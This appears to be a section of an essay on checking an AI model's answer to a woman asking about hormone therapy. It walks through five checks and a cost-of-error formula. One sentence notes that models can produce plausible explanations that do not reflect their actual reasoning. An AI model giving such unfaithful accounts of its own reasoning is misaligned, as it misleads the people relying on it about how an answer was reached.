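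### A 52-year-old asks about hormone therapy

Five checks held up well enough across the cases to be useful, though none would have exposed Millikan's mistake before 1928. They are the date of the evidence, the population studied, whether the sources are independent, whether anyone can verify the answer, and the consequences of an error.

Suppose a healthy 52-year-old woman with hot flashes asks an AI assistant whether to take hormones. She might get either of two bad answers. The alarming one is that hormones cause heart disease and breast cancer, so she should take the lowest dose for the shortest time. The optimistic one is that starting now will halve her risk of heart disease.

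She can first ask when the advice was current. The alarming answer fails this test because the FDA dropped the advice about dose and duration in 2025. The glowing answer passes because it comes from a government announcement made that year. But newer advice is not always better, as the CDC page on autism also shows.

Next she can ask who took part in the studies and how they came to take the drug. The alarming answer applies the 2002 trial's results well beyond the pill it tested and the mostly older women who took part. The glowing answer relies on a benefit seen among women who had chosen to take hormones, and the trial did not confirm that benefit. This check is the most useful of the five here because it finds a problem in both answers.

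The assistant may cite ten web pages for either answer, so she should ask what each page relies on. Ten pages repeating the old warning may all rely on one trial, and ten claiming a halved risk may all rely on one press release. Medical societies that have read the trial critically add some evidence, as Goldman's formula allows. The reanalysis of the Nurses' Health Study adds more, because that study followed different women and its results largely agreed with the trial's once researchers compared the groups properly.

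She can verify only some parts of an answer. She can open the guideline the assistant cites and look for the recommendation. If she takes hormones, she will probably know within a few months whether her hot flashes have improved, although they might have improved anyway. She will never learn from her own experience whether the hormones changed her risk of a heart attack, so she has to depend on trials for that.

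Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to state the conditions that would invalidate a conclusion. She can already ask, "What facts about me would make this advice wrong?" A good reply would mention a past blood clot, stroke, heart attack or certain cancers. She should treat the reply as a list of things to check, not as an account of how the assistant reached its answer, because models can produce plausible explanations that do not reflect their actual reasoning.

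The cost of error determines how much checking is worthwhile. A check is worth making if

cost of the check < *p* × *q* × *L*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *q* is the chance that the check would reveal this, and *L* is the harm it would prevent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one answer in ten is wrong. If a second assistant would expose a fifth of the errors, asking it catches two bad answers in a hundred. A doctor who knows her history and would expose four fifths catches eight. The second assistant is nearly free, so it is worth asking, but it is a poor replacement for the appointment.

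She also has to compare the harm from each mistake. If she wrongly declines hormones, she has hot flashes and bad sleep, but she can change her mind next year. If she wrongly takes the combined pill for five years, she takes on an added risk of breast cancer, which the doctors Bass and Kasper estimate at about 20 extra cases per 1,000 women by age 69. With mild symptoms, she loses little by waiting until she has seen a doctor. With severe ones, waiting prolongs her suffering, so she has good reason to book the appointment soon. If she only wanted to know why hot flashes happen, a wrong answer would do her almost no harm, and she could reasonably trust the assistant.
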